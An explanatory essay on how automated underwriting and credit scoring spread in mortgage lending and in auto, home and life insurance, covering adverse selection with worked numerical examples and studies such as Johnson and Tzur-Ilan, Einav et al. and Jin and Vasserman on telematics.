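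Competition also pushed lenders to automate. In *The Effect of Automated Underwriting on the Profitability of Mortgage Securitization*, Passmore and Sparks (1997), of the Federal Reserve Board and Mills College, noted that lenders had little experience with credit scoring for mortgages, which raised doubts about its reliability. They wrote that intense competition was overriding those doubts and "hastening the rapid adoption of these techniques." They made the remark in a footnote and gave no data to support it, but they were describing what they saw while lenders were still deciding. Their account suggests that firms may automate before they know that the machine is better.

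American Banker's *Mortgage Industry's Need for Speed Played Big Role in Crisis* points out that lenders competed on service because their loans were nearly identical. The gain in speed was modest for homebuyers, though. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan find that the first lenders to automate were three or four days faster than similar lenders at closing purchase loans, and six to eleven days faster at turning applicants down.

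Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac increased competition among lenders by giving small ones underwriting software that only the largest had been able to build. Each also promoted its software to gain market share. Neither accepted approvals from the other's system, so a lender that chose one had a reason to keep selling loans to the same company. In Passmore and Sparks' model, automation lowers mortgage rates but also reduces the two companies' profits, because lenders can more cheaply identify the safest borrowers and keep those loans instead of selling them.

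The buyers' standards came to favor software directly. In late 2017, Fannie Mae's guidelines for manual underwriting normally limited a borrower's debt payments to 36 percent of income, or 45 percent with good enough credit and savings. Its software, Desktop Underwriter, could approve up to 50 percent. A lender that used only human underwriters could not sell Fannie Mae a loan at the 50 percent limit, however good its underwriters were.

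Lenders would probably have automated without a push from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Countrywide, one of the largest, introduced its own system in 1993 because it was short of qualified underwriters. Credit card companies had used credit scoring for years, and car lenders adopted it too, although Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac don't buy their loans. The two companies probably had less influence on whether lenders automated than on how soon smaller lenders did and which rules all lenders used.

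### Larger loans and higher house prices

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan could separate the effect of new lending rules from that of automation because the two systems started with different rules. They compared the first lenders to use Loan Prospector with the first to use Desktop Underwriter, before and after trials began in 1994. Both groups had automated, but only the Loan Prospector group had new rules. The lenders seem to have chosen a system mainly based on which company they already sold loans to, so it is less likely that the more aggressive lenders picked Loan Prospector.

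Among borrowers in the same ZIP code and income group, Loan Prospector lenders began making larger loans. The share of loans above two and a half times the borrower's income rose by about two percentage points, or roughly 10 percent, from an average of 22 percent. The first version of the study, *Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom* (2025), had put the relative increase at 18 percent. The average loan grew by about 5 percent of income, or $2,000 for someone earning $40,000. The increase was similar for rich and poor borrowers.

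House prices also rose by an extra 1.8 percent by 1996 where the first Loan Prospector lenders had a market share 4.4 percentage points higher. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found no clear increase where lenders had adopted Desktop Underwriter, which suggests that the new rules, rather than the software alone, pushed prices up.

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan calculate that the spread of both systems could have raised national house prices by 16 percent between 1993 and 2005. This estimate is much less certain than the local result, because it assumes that later adopters had the same effect as the first ones and that local price rises add up to a national one. Foote and colleagues think the looser income rules of the 1990s had only a small effect on prices. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan reply that this assumes lenders adopted the software immediately, when in fact it spread over several years.

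Shared software also linked housing markets that had little else in common. When lenders use their own underwriters, one lender's lax judgment affects mainly its own customers, but Freddie Mac can update Loan Prospector once and loosen standards at every lender that uses it. After lenders adopted the system, house prices moved more closely together in counties where different lenders used it, but the effect was small. A typical increase in shared use raised the correlation between two counties' prices by about one percentage point.

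### What underwriters still do by hand

Underwriters still handle applications that the software doesn't approve. The loans that lenders made from such applications in 2018 and 2019 took about six days longer to close than loans for which the lender used no automated system. In 2006, according to Credit Slips, the software couldn't assess people with little or no credit history, and lenders typically underwrote the riskier subprime loans by hand.

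Some human underwriting existed because a public agency required it. Until August 2016, the Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages for many buyers with small down payments, required a human underwriter for borrowers with credit scores below 620 and debt payments above 43 percent of income. It then let software approve these borrowers.

A change to Desktop Underwriter in July 2017 offers some evidence that people had been correcting its mistakes. Fannie Mae had added hidden restrictions to the software because lenders reported borrowers' incomes and debts so unreliably around the financial crisis. Before the change, the software approved only about half of applicants with debt payments above 45 percent of income. Fannie Mae removed the restrictions once the data had improved, and approvals for this group rose by about 40 percent. Rahman finds no sign that these borrowers then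 fell behind on payments more often than others, so the old version had probably failed to approve many people who could repay.

The lenders' own approval rates rose less in counties with more loan officers per applicant. A likely reason is that officers there had already been gathering extra information and getting some of these borrowers approved by hand. Those counties may differ in other ways, so randomized comparisons of people and machines are a better test. But if this explanation is right, the officers' work was useful, and Fannie Mae removed much of the need for it by updating the software.

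## Adverse selection: why a lender with worse predictions gets worse borrowers

When a mortgage lender sells a loan to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, it passes on most of the risk that the borrower will default. A lender that keeps its loans bears that risk itself, and its losses depend partly on how well its rivals predict default. If a rival can pick out the safer borrowers, the lender can be left with riskier ones even if it doesn't change how it lends.

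### One lender that can't tell borrowers apart

Suppose 1,000 people each want to borrow $10,000 for a year. Half are safe, with a 2 percent chance of default, and half are risky, with a 10 percent chance. A lender pays nothing for the money it lends and gets nothing back from a borrower who defaults.

The first lender can't tell the two groups apart, so it charges everyone the same interest rate. On average 6 percent of its borrowers default, and the other 94 percent have to repay enough to cover everything it lent. It breaks even at the rate *r* where 0.94 × (1 + *r*) = 1, which is 6.4 percent. At that rate it makes about $213,000 on the safe borrowers and loses the same amount on the risky ones.

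Then a rival enters the market that can tell the groups apart. It would break even on safe borrowers at just over 2 percent, so it makes a profit by offering them 4 percent, and all the safe borrowers switch to it.

| | Rate | Amount lent | Amount repaid | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lender, before the rival arrives | 6.4% | $10,000,000 | $10,000,000 | 0 |
| Rival, lending to the safe half | 4% | $5,000,000 | $5,096,000 | +$96,000 |
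| First lender, left with the risky half | 6.4% | $5,000,000 | $4,787,000 | −$213,000 |
| First lender, after raising its rate | 11.1% | $5,000,000 | $5,000,000 | 0 |

The first lender now loses about 4.3 cents on each dollar it lends. Matching the rival's 4 percent wouldn't help, because even if every borrower came back, it would lose 2.2 cents on the dollar. It can stop the losses by charging 11.1 percent, but then it has lost half its customers for good. If the law capped interest at 10 percent, it would have to stop lending.

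### When every lender's test makes mistakes

Real lenders can't sort borrowers perfectly. *Credit-Worthiness Tests and Interbank Competition* (Broecker, 1990) models banks that use imperfect tests. In the model, each bank tests every applicant at no cost, makes mistakes independently of the other banks, and never sees their results. Applicants apply to every bank and take the lowest rate they can get.

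Suppose banks give such a test to the same 1,000 people, and it passes 80 percent of the safe applicants and 20 percent of the risky ones. A single bank that lends to everyone who passes gets 400 safe borrowers and 100 risky ones. Their default rate is 3.6 percent, so the bank breaks even at an interest rate of about 3.7 percent.

If a second bank charges slightly more, anyone who passes both banks' tests borrows from the cheaper one. The second bank therefore lends only to people who passed its test and failed the first bank's.

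| Who borrows from the bank | Safe | Risky | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who passes its test | 400 | 100 | 3.6% |
| Those who pass, but fail at a cheaper bank with an equally good test | 80 | 80 | 6.0% |
| Those who pass, but fail at a cheaper bank with a better test | 40 | 90 | 7.5% |

In the second row, the bank's borrowers are exactly as risky as the whole population, so its test hasn't helped it. In the third row, the cheaper bank's test passes 90 percent of safe applicants and 10 percent of risky ones, and the bank with the weaker test would do better by lending to people at random. A bank that wins a borrower may have won only because other banks had good reasons to say no. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

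If two equally accurate banks both charge 4 percent interest, they share the applicants who passed both banks' tests, and each has a default rate of 4.2 percent and loses money. If one of them cuts its interest rate to 3.9 percent, its default rate falls to 3.6 percent and it makes a small profit. Broecker showed that when all banks charge the same interest rate, each always has an incentive to undercut the others, because a lower rate attracts better borrowers as well as more of them.

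Adding banks also makes the average borrower riskier, because a risky applicant gets more chances to pass a test by luck. With five banks in the example, 67 percent of risky applicants pass at least one test, and the default rate among everyone who can get a loan rises from 3.6 to 5.2 percent.

A lender with worse predictions gets worse borrowers, but it doesn't always have to close. *Bank Competition and Capital Allocation* (Eggenberger 2006) shows that when two banks compete, the less accurate one can survive by charging the highest rate borrowers will accept, as long as that covers its losses on people the better bank turned down. This contradicts Broecker's expectation that if one bank had a better test than the rest, only that bank would stay in business.

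The effect of an improvement also depends on whether one lender has it or all of them do. *Information Technology and Financial Services Competition* (Hauswald and Marquez, 2003) distinguishes a better ability to process information from easier access to it. Better processing raises interest rates and bank profits, presumably because less informed rivals become warier of competing. Easier access, for example when information leaks from one lender to another, lowers interest rates and makes screening less profitable.

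### The older model from insurance

Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, had already shown how one firm's offer can ruin another firm's pool of customers. In their model, customers differ only in their chance of an accident, which they know and insurers don't. All customers dislike risk, and each buys one policy. Insurers set both the price and the amount of cover, and new insurers can enter freely.

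Suppose an accident costs $10,000, and half of drivers have a 2 percent chance of one while the other half have a 10 percent chance. An insurer that covers everyone in full breaks even at a premium of $600. A rival then offers $6,000 of cover for $250. A driver who switches saves $350 but gives up $4,000 of cover. The lost cover is worth $400 on average to high-risk drivers, so they stay. It is worth only $80 on average to low-risk drivers, who will probably accept some extra risk to save $350. The first insurer is left with high-risk drivers, who each pay $600 but claim $1,000 on average.

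The rival insurer didn't need data about the drivers, because they sorted themselves by choosing a policy. In the lending example, the rival lender needed data, but the borrowers didn't need to know how risky they were. Insurers now use data to sort customers too.

Rothschild and Stiglitz conclude that a single policy for everyone can't last. If the market settles, high-risk customers buy full cover at a high price, and low-risk customers buy partial cover at a low one. But if there are few high-risk customers, the market may never settle, because some insurer can always profit by changing its offer. Azevedo and Gottlieb (2017) criticize the model for sometimes having no stable outcome, and for letting customers differ in only one way. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko find in *Characterization, Existence, and Pareto Optimality in Insurance Markets with Asymmetric Information* that a stable outcome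 always exists once firms and customers can choose what information to disclose.

### A car lender before and after credit scoring

Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2013), in *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending*, found that credit scoring raised profit by roughly $1,000 per loan at a company that financed used cars for people with low incomes or poor credit records. This is the best measurement of what better prediction was worth to a single lender.

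An earlier draft, *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (2009), describes the company in detail. Its average loan was about $9,000, at an interest rate close to 30 percent, and fewer than 40 percent of borrowers repaid in full. Many applicants had probably tried other lenders first, since the average applicant's credit report recorded about nine lender inquiries. Until June 2001 the company didn't look at these reports. Dealership staff asked applicants about their income, work and debts, often without writing the answers down, and the minimum down payment was $600 for every buyer. The company then began using credit records and its own scoring formula to set each applicant's minimum down payment and how expensive a car they could finance.

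Einav and colleagues compared loans made in 2000 with those made between July 2001 and June 2002. They left out the first half of 2001, when the company was using a simple income rule. Because the company had no scores for the earlier applicants, the researchers sorted everyone into risk groups by income and debt.

The profit came from risky and safe borrowers in roughly equal amounts, but for different reasons:

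- Risky applicants now had to pay more than $1,000 up front on average. The share who bought a car fell by more than half, from almost one in four. Among those who did buy, the default rate fell from 70 to 62 percent, and profit per loan rose by about $1,200.
- Safe applicants bought cars about as often as before and defaulted about as often, but the company lent them more money for better cars. The average price they paid rose by $1,125, while the cars cost the company only $431 more. Profit per loan rose by about $1,060.

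The company hardly used interest rates to separate the two groups, because most of its loans were already at or near the legal maximum.

A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, and in this case the number of applicants fell by 12 percent and unemployment rose. But the estimated gains were larger after Einav and colleagues adjusted for local economic conditions, and every dealership became more profitable. The gain came from new data as well as a new formula, so a lender that already used credit reports would probably have gained less.

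The evidence on whether scoring narrowed the gap between dealerships is weaker. Before scoring, the most profitable third earned about $1,000 more per sale than the least profitable third, mainly because their borrowers repaid more often. The 2009 draft found that scoring did not narrow this gap. The published abstract of *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending* reports that it did, and suggests that the scores made up for differences in how well each dealership knew its customers. If the later result is right, scoring helped most at the dealerships that had been worst at judging borrowers themselves.

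The company kept its dealership staff. They still helped customers choose a car and discussed financing with them, but headquarters now controlled more of the terms.

### Evidence on who gets the worse borrowers

The car study doesn't show what happened to competing lenders that had no such formula. *The Winner's Curse in Banking* (1997) presents what it describes as the first empirical evidence that applicants rejected by one bank worsen the applicant pool for other banks. Gorton and He (2005), in *Bank Credit Cycles*, find that credit card lenders' performance relative to their rivals helps predict how much they lend afterward. This is consistent with banks worrying about picking up one another's rejects, but the evidence is indirect.

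*Please, stay put* (2018) studies borrowers who left lenders that knew them well for new lenders that dealt with them at arm's length. The new lenders' loans to these borrowers were riskier, mainly because of adverse selection. The advantage here belonged to lenders with long relationships, so adverse selection favors the lender that knows more about the borrower. That can be one whose loan officers have good soft information, even if a competitor has newer technology.

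Evidence on online lenders is mixed. *Fintech Lending and Credit Market Competition* cites a 2019 study by Cornaggia and colleagues in which these lenders took profitable borrowers from banks. But Di Maggio and Yao, in *Fintech Borrowers*, find that online lenders first gained customers by lending to riskier people and later moved to safer ones. The online lenders' borrowers were also more likely to default than people with the same characteristics who borrowed from traditional lenders.

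Lenders don't always respond to the threat of adverse selection. *The Relationship Dilemma* (Mishra, Prabhala and Rajan, 2018) reports that after credit scores became available in India in late 2007, state-owned banks were much slower than private banks to use them for existing customers. The state-owned banks often lent to these customers without checking their scores. In the United States, the IBM Center for The Business of Government warned that federal loan programs could suffer adverse selection if they adopted scoring more slowly than private lenders, but that was a prediction.

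None of these studies follows lenders that went without a new scoring model while their neighbors adopted one. The theory and the evidence from less informed lenders make it likely that such lenders got worse borrowers, but do not show how much worse or how fast.

### Using the score and keeping the underwriter

Adverse selection hurts a lender that knows less about borrowers than its rivals do. The lender can fix that by giving a human underwriter the same score its rivals use. In the original example, the first lender was losing about $425 on each loan to the risky borrowers it had left. Suppose it buys the rival's model and pays an underwriter $100 to review each $10,000 loan. It can now offer safe borrowers 4 percent and make an average of $92 a loan. The rival makes $192 because it doesn't pay an underwriter.

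BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends to small businesses, tested how credit scores affect its credit committee's decisions. According to the research center J-PAL, researchers randomly divided 1,422 loan applications into three groups, and the committee judged one group without scores. NextBillion's *Scoring for Access* reports that scores helped the committee lend more to safer borrowers and less to riskier ones, although the average loan size and the default rate didn't change. The committee also reached more decisions. Three quarters of that increase came before members saw the score, apparently because they used the information they already had when they knew a score was coming.

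*The Incentive Effect of Scores* also reports that lending became more profitable and that managers had to step in less often. The experiment compared a committee that had scores with one that didn't, so it doesn't show whether the scores alone would have done as well. It does show that a bank can gain from better predictions while people still make the decisions.

A lender therefore needs another reason to remove the underwriter, and the most obvious is cost. If competition pushes the rate for safe borrowers down to about 2 percent, a lender that spends $100 on each review has to charge about 3.1 percent. It will lose customers, but safe and risky borrowers will both have a reason to leave, so those who stay needn't be riskier. On a much larger loan, such as a mortgage, the same $100 would hardly affect the rate.

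Delay can bring adverse selection back. Safe applicants are more likely to have other offers, so they may be the first to leave while an underwriter is still reading the file.

An underwriter may also overrule the score and make the decision worse. Suppose the underwriter wrongly offers the 4 percent rate to 50 risky applicants. They will all accept, since other lenders would charge them 11.1 percent, and the lender will lose an average of $640 on each. The total loss is $32,000, a third of the $96,000 the lender could earn from lending to all the safe borrowers without reviews. If the underwriter offers the 4 percent rate to a safe applicant whom the model wrongly marked as risky, the lender gains only $192. Leaving aside the underwriter's pay, these overrides make money only if at least 77 percent of them are right. Experiments, such as a randomized one with car loans, can test whether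 real underwriters do that well.

### Where the pressure is weaker

The original example assumes that every safe borrower notices the better offer. If only one in five does, the first lender keeps 400 safe borrowers along with the 500 risky ones, and loses about half a cent on each dollar instead of 4.3 cents. It can break even by raising its rate from 6.4 to 6.9 percent.

Many borrowers don't shop around much. Argyle, Nadauld and Palmer (2016), in *Credit Constraints and Search Frictions*, studied several million car loans and found that similar borrowers in the same metropolitan area paid quite different rates because lenders used different pricing rules. These differences had larger effects where comparing lenders was harder. *A simulation model for risk and pricing competition* finds that even a slightly more accurate credit score is worth a lot to a lender, and worth more when applicants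 compare more offers. Comparison websites should therefore make a poor model more costly for a lender.

Adverse selection is also weaker when all lenders buy the same score. Two banks that use the same score approve the same people, so neither ends up lending to applicants the other rejected. *The Winner's Curse in Banking* suggests that commercial credit scores reduce adverse selection in this way.

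Lenders that use the same credit score can still gain an advantage by making better predictions of their own. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, compared a widely used score with a machine learning model and found that the score put many borrowers in the wrong risk group, especially those with low scores. The car lender built its own formula because most of its applicants had bad credit records, and it needed to distinguish people who had had temporary trouble from those who would keep defaulting.

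The most accurate model isn't necessarily the most profitable, because lending to a company that goes bankrupt costs far more than turning away one that would have repaid. In *Benchmarking Machine Learning Models to Predict Corporate Bankruptcy*, Alanis, Chava and Shah (2022) found that one type of model predicted bankruptcies best, but they singled out another for the large profits it made in simulated competition between lenders.

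Competition can discourage lenders from investing in prediction. Suppose a model costs $1 million a year and saves $50 a loan. A lender must make at least 20,000 loans a year to cover the cost. Yannelis and Zhang (2021) argue in *Competition and Selection in Credit Markets* that when many lenders divide a market, each has less reason to pay for good screening. In US car lending, they find that borrowers fell behind on payments less often in markets with fewer, larger lenders, and that lenders in those markets were more likely to buy extra data on borrowers. These are correlations, but they suggest that more competition doesn't always lead to better predictions.

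The law can also limit what lenders use to sort borrowers. American lenders, for example, may not base credit decisions on race or sex. If a forbidden fact were the only way to tell safe borrowers from risky ones, the original 6.4 percent rate could last. But lenders may find permitted data that predict some of the same differences. The law would also have to cover every competitor, since a lender it didn't cover could still offer the safe borrowers 4 percent.

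## Automated pricing and underwriting in auto, home and life insurance

A car insurer that charges safe drivers too much can lose them to a better-informed rival, just as a lender can lose safe borrowers it fails to identify. Car insurers responded by setting prices for ever narrower groups of drivers, which left their underwriters with less to decide. Home insurers automated partly because some of their risks can't be seen by examining houses one at a time. Life insurers automated to avoid slow and expensive medical tests.

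### From rating cells to formulas

A traditional car insurance rate manual sorted drivers into cells, one for each combination of characteristics such as age group, location and driving record, and everyone in a cell paid the same rate. The cells couldn't be very small. Five characteristics with ten categories each make 100,000 cells, so an insurer with a million customers would have about ten drivers in each. In one large insurer's data, analyzed in *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021), a driver filed a liability claim about once in ten years. At that rate, a cell of ten drivers would produce about one claim a year, far too few to set a price.

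Generalized linear models, which the R Street Institute, a think tank, says insurers introduced in the 1990s, get around this by estimating the effect of each characteristic from all drivers at once. In a common version, the effects add up on a logarithmic scale:

log(expected claims) = base + age effect + location effect + record effect + …

In dollars, the effects multiply. If the base cost is $500 a year, and being 24 multiplies it by 1.8, a speeding ticket by 1.2, and living in a quiet town by 0.9, the expected cost is $972. For the five characteristics above, the insurer has to estimate 46 numbers instead of 100,000. The model also avoids charging twice for the same risk. If young drivers get more tickets, a simple average for young drivers already includes some of the cost of those tickets, so adding a separate charge for a ticket would count that part twice.

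An underwriter used to judge whether the 24-year-old's ticket reflected a lapse or a habit. A formula can't distinguish the two either, so the insurer charges for the average risk. An insurer with only a few prices has to turn away anyone too risky for the highest one, but an insurer with hundreds can offer almost everyone a price. By 2005, insurers were moving from a handful of price tiers to hundreds, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Insurers stand by rating criteria* (2005). Most still assigned each applicant to a risk pool before adjusting the price, but some had begun to skip that step and price applicants individually.

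### Credit scores in car insurance

Fair Isaac, the company behind the best-known credit score, introduced a score for home insurance in 1993 and one for car insurance in 1995. These scores use a person's borrowing record to predict insurance claims rather than missed payments. The Federal Trade Commission's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) found that the fifteen largest car insurers all used them.

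To test whether the scores predicted claims, the commission combined records from five insurers, covering 1.4 million policies in force between July 2000 and June 2001. It divided drivers into ten equal groups by score. Insurers paid nearly twice as much for damage to other people's property by drivers in the lowest-scoring group as by those in the highest. The difference was still 1.7 times after the commission accounted for age, driving history and other standard factors. It arose mostly because low scorers filed more claims, rather than larger ones. A separate industry database of claims showed a similar pattern, although the pattern was weaker for some types of cover in the months after the study period.

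Even so, a score is weak evidence about any one driver. In the lowest-scoring group, insurers received only about 12 collision claims a year for every 100 cars. An underwriter who met a careful driver with bad credit could be right to doubt the score, but would need to be right about many such drivers before the insurer noticed a benefit.

Nobody knows exactly why the scores work. Perhaps people who are careful with money also drive carefully, or people short of money claim for small dents that others would pay for themselves. The commission tested whether low scorers cost more because they neglect their cars. If so, the scores should matter much less for new cars, but low scorers still cost 1.68 times as much for the newest cars, compared with 1.81 times for the oldest.

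The commission estimated that using scores would lower predicted costs for 59 percent of customers, with a median fall of 13 percent, and raise them for the other 41 percent, with a median rise of 16 percent. Predicted costs rose by an average of 10 percent for African Americans and 4.2 percent for Hispanics. Only about one percentage point of each increase came from the score acting as a stand-in for race or ethnicity, but customers pay the whole increase.

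Wykle (2023) argues in *Risk Classification*, an actuarial working paper, that credit scores add costs without making the market more efficient. Wykle reasons that scores don't change how people drive or what insurance they buy, so total claims stay the same while insurers pay for the data. One insurer can still profit by using scores to take another's safe drivers, much as a fast trader profits from a race that costs investors money overall. The commission found weak evidence that scores do affect what people buy, and may lead more drivers to go without insurance. Claims involving uninsured drivers rose relative to injury claims in states that allowed scores and fell slightly in states that didn't. But few customers' premiums reflected scores yet, and the second group included only four states.

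### Progressive takes safe drivers from its rivals

Progressive at first mainly insured high-risk drivers, whom many insurers didn't want. In the early 1990s it began using the pricing methods it had developed for those drivers to find ordinary drivers whom other insurers were overcharging, and offered them the same cover for less. The commission, citing a Harvard case study, says that Progressive's success gave other insurers a strong reason to improve their predictions, and that many responded by using credit scores more. David Cummings, a researcher at an insurance data company, told a conference that car insurance rate plans had been "fairly static" for decades before credit scoring, as Canadian Underwriter reported.

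Allstate was another early adopter. State Farm, the largest car insurer, had studied credit data since the mid-1990s but used it cautiously. Olson (2002) reports that State Farm did not use credit scores for renewals and sent applicants without a credit history through its regular underwriting. After losing market share, it also moved to finer price tiers in 2005, according to PropertyCasualty360's *State Farm embraces new pricing* (2005). An analyst quoted in the article thought Allstate, Safeco and Progressive were still far ahead.

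Many of the agents who sold these companies' policies wanted lawmakers to ban credit scoring. Swift (2002), a leader of State Farm's agents, wrote in the opinion piece *The Real Truth About Credit Scoring* that agents' associations at State Farm, Allstate, Farmers and Nationwide all supported a ban. Swift's stated objection was that scoring was discriminatory, but agents who knew their customers also had a business reason to object to a formula that could raise those customers' premiums.

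The table shows how the market changed. State Farm's 1990s figure comes from the business case study *Progressive Insurance* (2017). Progressive's 2024 share is calculated from premium totals in Autobody News' *Top U.S. Auto Insurers Expand Market Share in 2024, Led by Progressive*. The other figures are taken or calculated from *Progressive now No. 1 US private auto insurer for full 12 months* (Rupawala, Woleben and Zawacki, 2026).

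| Period | Progressive | State Farm | Changes in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | under 3% | 21.1% | |
| 2013 | | | GEICO passes Allstate to become second |
| 2022 | | | Progressive passes GEICO to become second |
| 2024 | 16.7% | 18.8% | |
| 2025 | 18.6% | 18.6% | |
| Year to March 2026 | | | Progressive passes State Farm, the leader since 1942 |

Progressive's growth is good evidence that better pricing wins customers, but State Farm lost only about two and a half percentage points of market share in roughly three decades, so most of Progressive's gain must have come from other insurers. State Farm's share in 2024 was its highest in 21 years. Policyholders own the company, so it had no shareholders demanding quick profits. Allstate adopted finer pricing early but still lost second place to GEICO, which competed mainly on low costs, selling directly to customers to avoid paying agents.

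At the 2019 annual meeting of Berkshire Hathaway, GEICO's owner, vice chairman Ajit Jain compared the two approaches. Progressive's loss ratio, the share of premiums an insurer pays out in claims, was about 12 points lower than GEICO's, but GEICO's expenses were seven points lower as a share of premiums, according to Insurance Journal's *Staff Cuts Help Fuel GEICO Profit* (2025). Progressive therefore kept about $50 more of every $1,000 in premiums.

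The average driver in Jin and Vasserman's data paid about $1,260 a year. If an insurer spent $60 for an underwriter to read each new application, the review would use up nearly 5 percent of the first year's premium, about as much as Progressive's whole advantage over GEICO. The review might still pay for itself if it prevented enough claims or if customers stayed for many years, but it would have to work very well on a policy this small.

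Pricing was only one reason for Progressive's recent growth. The company also raised its rates quickly when repair costs jumped after the pandemic, as CUNY's *How Progressive's quick response to record high auto insurance inflation* (2024) describes. An analyst quoted in Insurance Business' *Driving change* says GEICO deliberately gave up market share to improve its results.

GEICO's retreat also shows that staff cuts can be a misleading measure of automation. The company had reduced its workforce to about 30,000 by 2025, but that figure covers all employees, not just underwriters, and GEICO had chosen to insure fewer drivers. According to the Insurance Journal headline, it was also not "pouring money" into AI.

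### Monitoring how people drive

In 1996, Progressive launched its first product that priced insurance by how people used their cars, as its managers recalled in Insider Monkey's *The Progressive Corporation (NYSE:PGR) Q4 2022 Earnings Call Transcript*. Modern versions use a device in the car or a phone app to record speed, hard braking, mileage and night driving. The industry calls this telematics.

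GEICO began its first such project only in 2019. In 2021 Jain admitted that GEICO had "clearly missed the bus" (S&P Global, 2025), and a year later he called telematics the "biggest culprit" in its poor performance against Progressive (Intelligent Insurer, 2022). By 2025 he considered GEICO's system about as good as anyone's.

*Cream Skimming* (Cather, 2018) uses the examples of credit scores and telematics to argue that insurers quickly copy successful pricing methods to avoid adverse selection. GEICO introduced telematics more than twenty years after Progressive's first product, which is hard to reconcile with this argument, although the early technology was limited. A large insurer with low costs could evidently go without a useful prediction tool for a long time.

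Jin and Vasserman's study helps explain why. They followed more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. During that time, the insurer introduced a voluntary program for new customers. Drivers who joined got a small discount immediately, then used a device that monitored their driving for up to six months. Good drivers got a further discount when they renewed.

Jin and Vasserman found that people drove about 30 percent more safely while the device was on. They compared the same drivers during and after monitoring, and used unmonitored drivers to account for general trends. This improvement explained 64 percent of the difference in claims between monitored and unmonitored drivers, and the rest came from safer people choosing to join. The data also predicted later claims. After monitoring ended, drivers in the best-scoring fifth cost 60 percent less than unmonitored drivers, and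 those in the worst fifth cost 40 percent more.

Only 10 to 20 percent of new customers completed the monitoring program. In theory, monitoring could spread to everyone, because as the safest drivers join, the insurer raises prices for the riskier people who remain, and the safest of those then join to avoid the increase. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver would need $93 to make up for their dislike of being monitored. Competition also kept the insurer from charging unmonitored drivers much more, since they could buy a cheap policy elsewhere. Still, the average customer gave up $284 a year by not switching to a better offer. Because few drivers accept monitoring and switching is limited, an insurer without monitoring loses its safe drivers slowly.

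At first, American insurers promised that monitoring would never raise a premium, according to Celent's *The other auto insurance telematics shoe drops* (2015). Monitoring can now raise premiums too. The Maryland Insurance Administration's *Telematics Survey Report* (2025) covers 18 insurers with about 81 percent of the state's market, 16 of which had monitoring programs. In 2023, monitoring raised the price of 23.6 percent of the enrolled policies that could change at renewal and lowered it for 31.2 percent. About 13 percent of these insurers' policies were enrolled, up from 9.5 percent in 2021.

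All 16 insurers told the regulator that they processed the data entirely automatically. Many regularly audit the data and systems, and many use software that flags unusual readings. Customers often have to catch the remaining errors. Policyholders typically have a few days to report a trip that the app recorded when they were passengers.

### Home insurance: data about the house and the disaster

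Home insurers used to learn about a house from the owner's application and sometimes an inspector's visit. Now software can often look up the building's age, size, construction, distance to a fire station and past claims from the address alone. Insurers can also buy aerial photographs, which software checks for worn roofs, overhanging branches or undeclared swimming pools.

Catastrophe models simulate thousands of possible fires or storms and add up the damage to all of an insurer's houses in each one. They measure a risk that no inspector could assess on a visit, because each house may look acceptable by itself even if one disaster could destroy them all. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 houses worth $300,000 each, and each has a 1 percent chance of burning down in a given year. The expected loss is $3 million a year wherever the houses are. If they are scattered across the country, actual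 losses will usually be close to that. If they all stand in one canyon where a single wildfire would destroy every house, the insurer will lose nothing in most years but has a 1 percent chance each year of losing $300 million.

NAMIC, a trade association of insurers, argues that competition in underwriting led to catastrophe models, which let an insurer avoid covering too many homes in one disaster-prone area. The models made possible a kind of decision that underwriters had not been making by hand. An underwriter who likes a particular house may now have to refuse it because the insurer already covers too many nearby.

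Credit scores also affect home insurance premiums. In *Pricing Protection*, Blonz, Hossain and colleagues (2026) matched 70 million policies with data on mortgages and disaster risk. Homeowners with low credit scores paid 24 percent more for identical coverage than those with high scores, and credit affected premiums as much as disaster risk did.

An inspector can find problems that aerial photographs miss, such as old wiring, a leaking water heater or a wood stove too close to a wall, and can tell a stained roof from a failing one. Automated image checks are most likely to cause trouble when an insurer cancels a policy without sending an inspector. The photograph may predate a new roof or show a neighbor's shed. The owner then has to prove the mistake before the policy ends, usually by sending photographs or paying a roofer for a report. A wrong cancellation loses the insurer one premium,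 which is less than it would pay for water damage from a bad roof it failed to spot. The insurer therefore has little financial reason to check every cancellation, even if many are mistaken.

### Life insurance without a blood test

A common life insurance policy fixes the premium for 20 years, so the insurer can't correct a pricing mistake after six months as a car insurer can. Traditionally, an applicant answered health questions, then a nurse or technician measured height, weight and blood pressure and took blood and urine samples. An underwriter read the results, often asked for doctors' records, and chose a rate. This could take weeks, and some applicants gave up.

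Accelerated underwriting replaces the tests for some applicants. It usually works like this:

1. The applicant answers detailed questions about health, smoking, work and family history online or by phone.
2. With the applicant's permission, software collects prescription records, driving records and information from earlier insurance applications. It may also collect electronic medical records and a credit-based score.
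3. A set of rules or a statistical model checks whether the answers and records agree, and estimates the applicant's risk of dying.
4. If the applicant looks healthy enough, the insurer offers a policy without a medical examination. Otherwise an underwriter takes over, and may order the traditional tests.

Insurers typically limit this route by age and amount of cover. Healthy people in their thirties and forties who want ordinary amounts of cover are the most likely to qualify. Someone who has heart disease or wants $10 million of cover will normally still deal with an underwriter.

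Without the tests, an insurer will give some people too good a rate. A smoker may deny smoking, for example, or an applicant may have diabetes that no doctor has diagnosed. The extra deaths among people whom full underwriting would have rated worse are known as mortality slippage. Suppose an insurer accepts 1,000 people at its best rate and expects 1 percent of them, or 10 people, to die during the policy. If 50 of the 1,000 have a 3 percent chance of dying, the expected number of deaths rises to 11, so mortality slippage is 10 percent.

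Whether that is too much depends on the size of the policies. If skipping the tests saves $150 an applicant, the insurer saves $150,000 on 1,000 applicants. With one extra death, it still gains $50,000 if each policy pays $100,000, but loses $850,000 if each pays $1 million. This is a good reason to keep underwriters and blood tests for large policies, even if the software is just as accurate on large policies as on small ones.

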